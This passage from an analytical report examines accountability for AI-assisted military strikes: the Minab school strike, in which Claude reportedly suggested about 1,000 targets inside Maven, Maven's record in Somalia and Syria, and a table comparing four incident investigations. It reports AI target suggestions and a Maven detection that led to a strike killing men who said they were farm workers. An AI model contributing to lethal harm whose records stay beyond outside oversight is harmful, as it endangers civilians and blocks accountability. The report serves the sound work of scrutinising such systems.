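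The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that Claude suggested the school. Futurism reported in March that investigators were still examining whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. To find out, investigators need the full history of the entry for the Minab site and records of the recommendation and the approval. None of this was public by mid-September 2026.

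The official review was also unpublished at that point. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike and that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. In July, American lawmakers demanded the release of the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some secrecy is understandable during a war, since a target file can reveal sources and methods, but the military could publish the history of one wrong label without revealing how it found other targets.

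Sources disagree even on how many people died at the school. Global Issues gives more than 150, about 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Citing Iranian state media, Gulf News gives 168 dead and the Washington Post report at least 175. The UN mission counts at least 178 dead in Minab and a second strike that killed 22, which implies at least 156 at the school.

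### Maven in Somalia

Researchers without access to individual files can still look for patterns across many strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars published in November, examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm.

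The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so an outsider can compare the periods before and after its arrival but not strikes with and without it. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose civilian deaths rise from 10 to 15 per hundred strikes, and Maven assisted one strike in five. If the other strikes stayed at 10, the assisted ones must have caused 35 deaths per hundred:

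(0.2 × 35) + (0.8 × 10) = 15

But the total would be the same if every strike had become more dangerous and Maven had made no difference, so the published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Commanders may also have attacked different kinds of targets, and researchers may have recorded casualties more thoroughly over time. Comparing deaths before and after Maven arrived therefore gives only weak evidence that Maven caused additional deaths. The comparison is better evidence against a confident claim that AI made the campaign safer, because a large benefit should have been visible unless other changes hid it. The military could make both possibilities testable by releasing a list of the strikes that used Maven, even if only to an outside researcher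 with a security clearance.

Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria in which such a link stayed hidden for seven years. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Until then, anyone investigating the deaths would not have known to ask about Maven's detection.

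### Where the four traces broke

| Case | Who held the main records | Where the trace broke | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | US Navy | Between the computer's altitude and the crew's spoken reports | Human error, which the displays made easier |
| Uber | Uber, which shared them with the NTSB | Between the lidar data and the changing labels | Technical |
| Tesla | Tesla, with remnants in the car's computer | Between the car's upload and the investigators, until 2024 | Access |
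| Minab | US military | Between the outdated label and the approval, for the public | Access |

The Uber case was the only one in which a neural network's weights posed the greatest difficulty, and that investigation still succeeded. The Vincennes inquiry had good machine data but could not establish what people had read and believed. In Key Largo and Minab, outsiders lacked access to existing records, so better attribution methods would not have helped them. Within the Pentagon, however, the problem at Minab was apparently a failed link between an analyst's note and a target list, well before anyone fired.

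Custody of the evidence also affected how quickly the facts emerged. The NTSB, which could legally demand records and had no stake in protecting Uber, published its timeline within two years. The Florida plaintiffs had a court's help but still depended on their opponent's search until they found evidence of their own. The Navy and the Pentagon investigated themselves. Self-investigation can be quick, since the Navy's report came out within weeks, but the organisation decides what to release and when.

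These cases cannot show how often traces fail, or why. They are known because many people died, a court or an independent agency became involved, or journalists kept asking. Minor errors, cancelled attacks, strikes with no surviving witnesses and problems that a log cleared up rarely produce a public record. All four cases involve American companies or forces, whose failures are unusually visible through courts, Congress and a free press. Countries with less public scrutiny may have worse records or hide them better. Because the Minab files are unpublished, none of the four cases offers a complete public trace of a military strike in which a learned component is known to have affected the choice of target.
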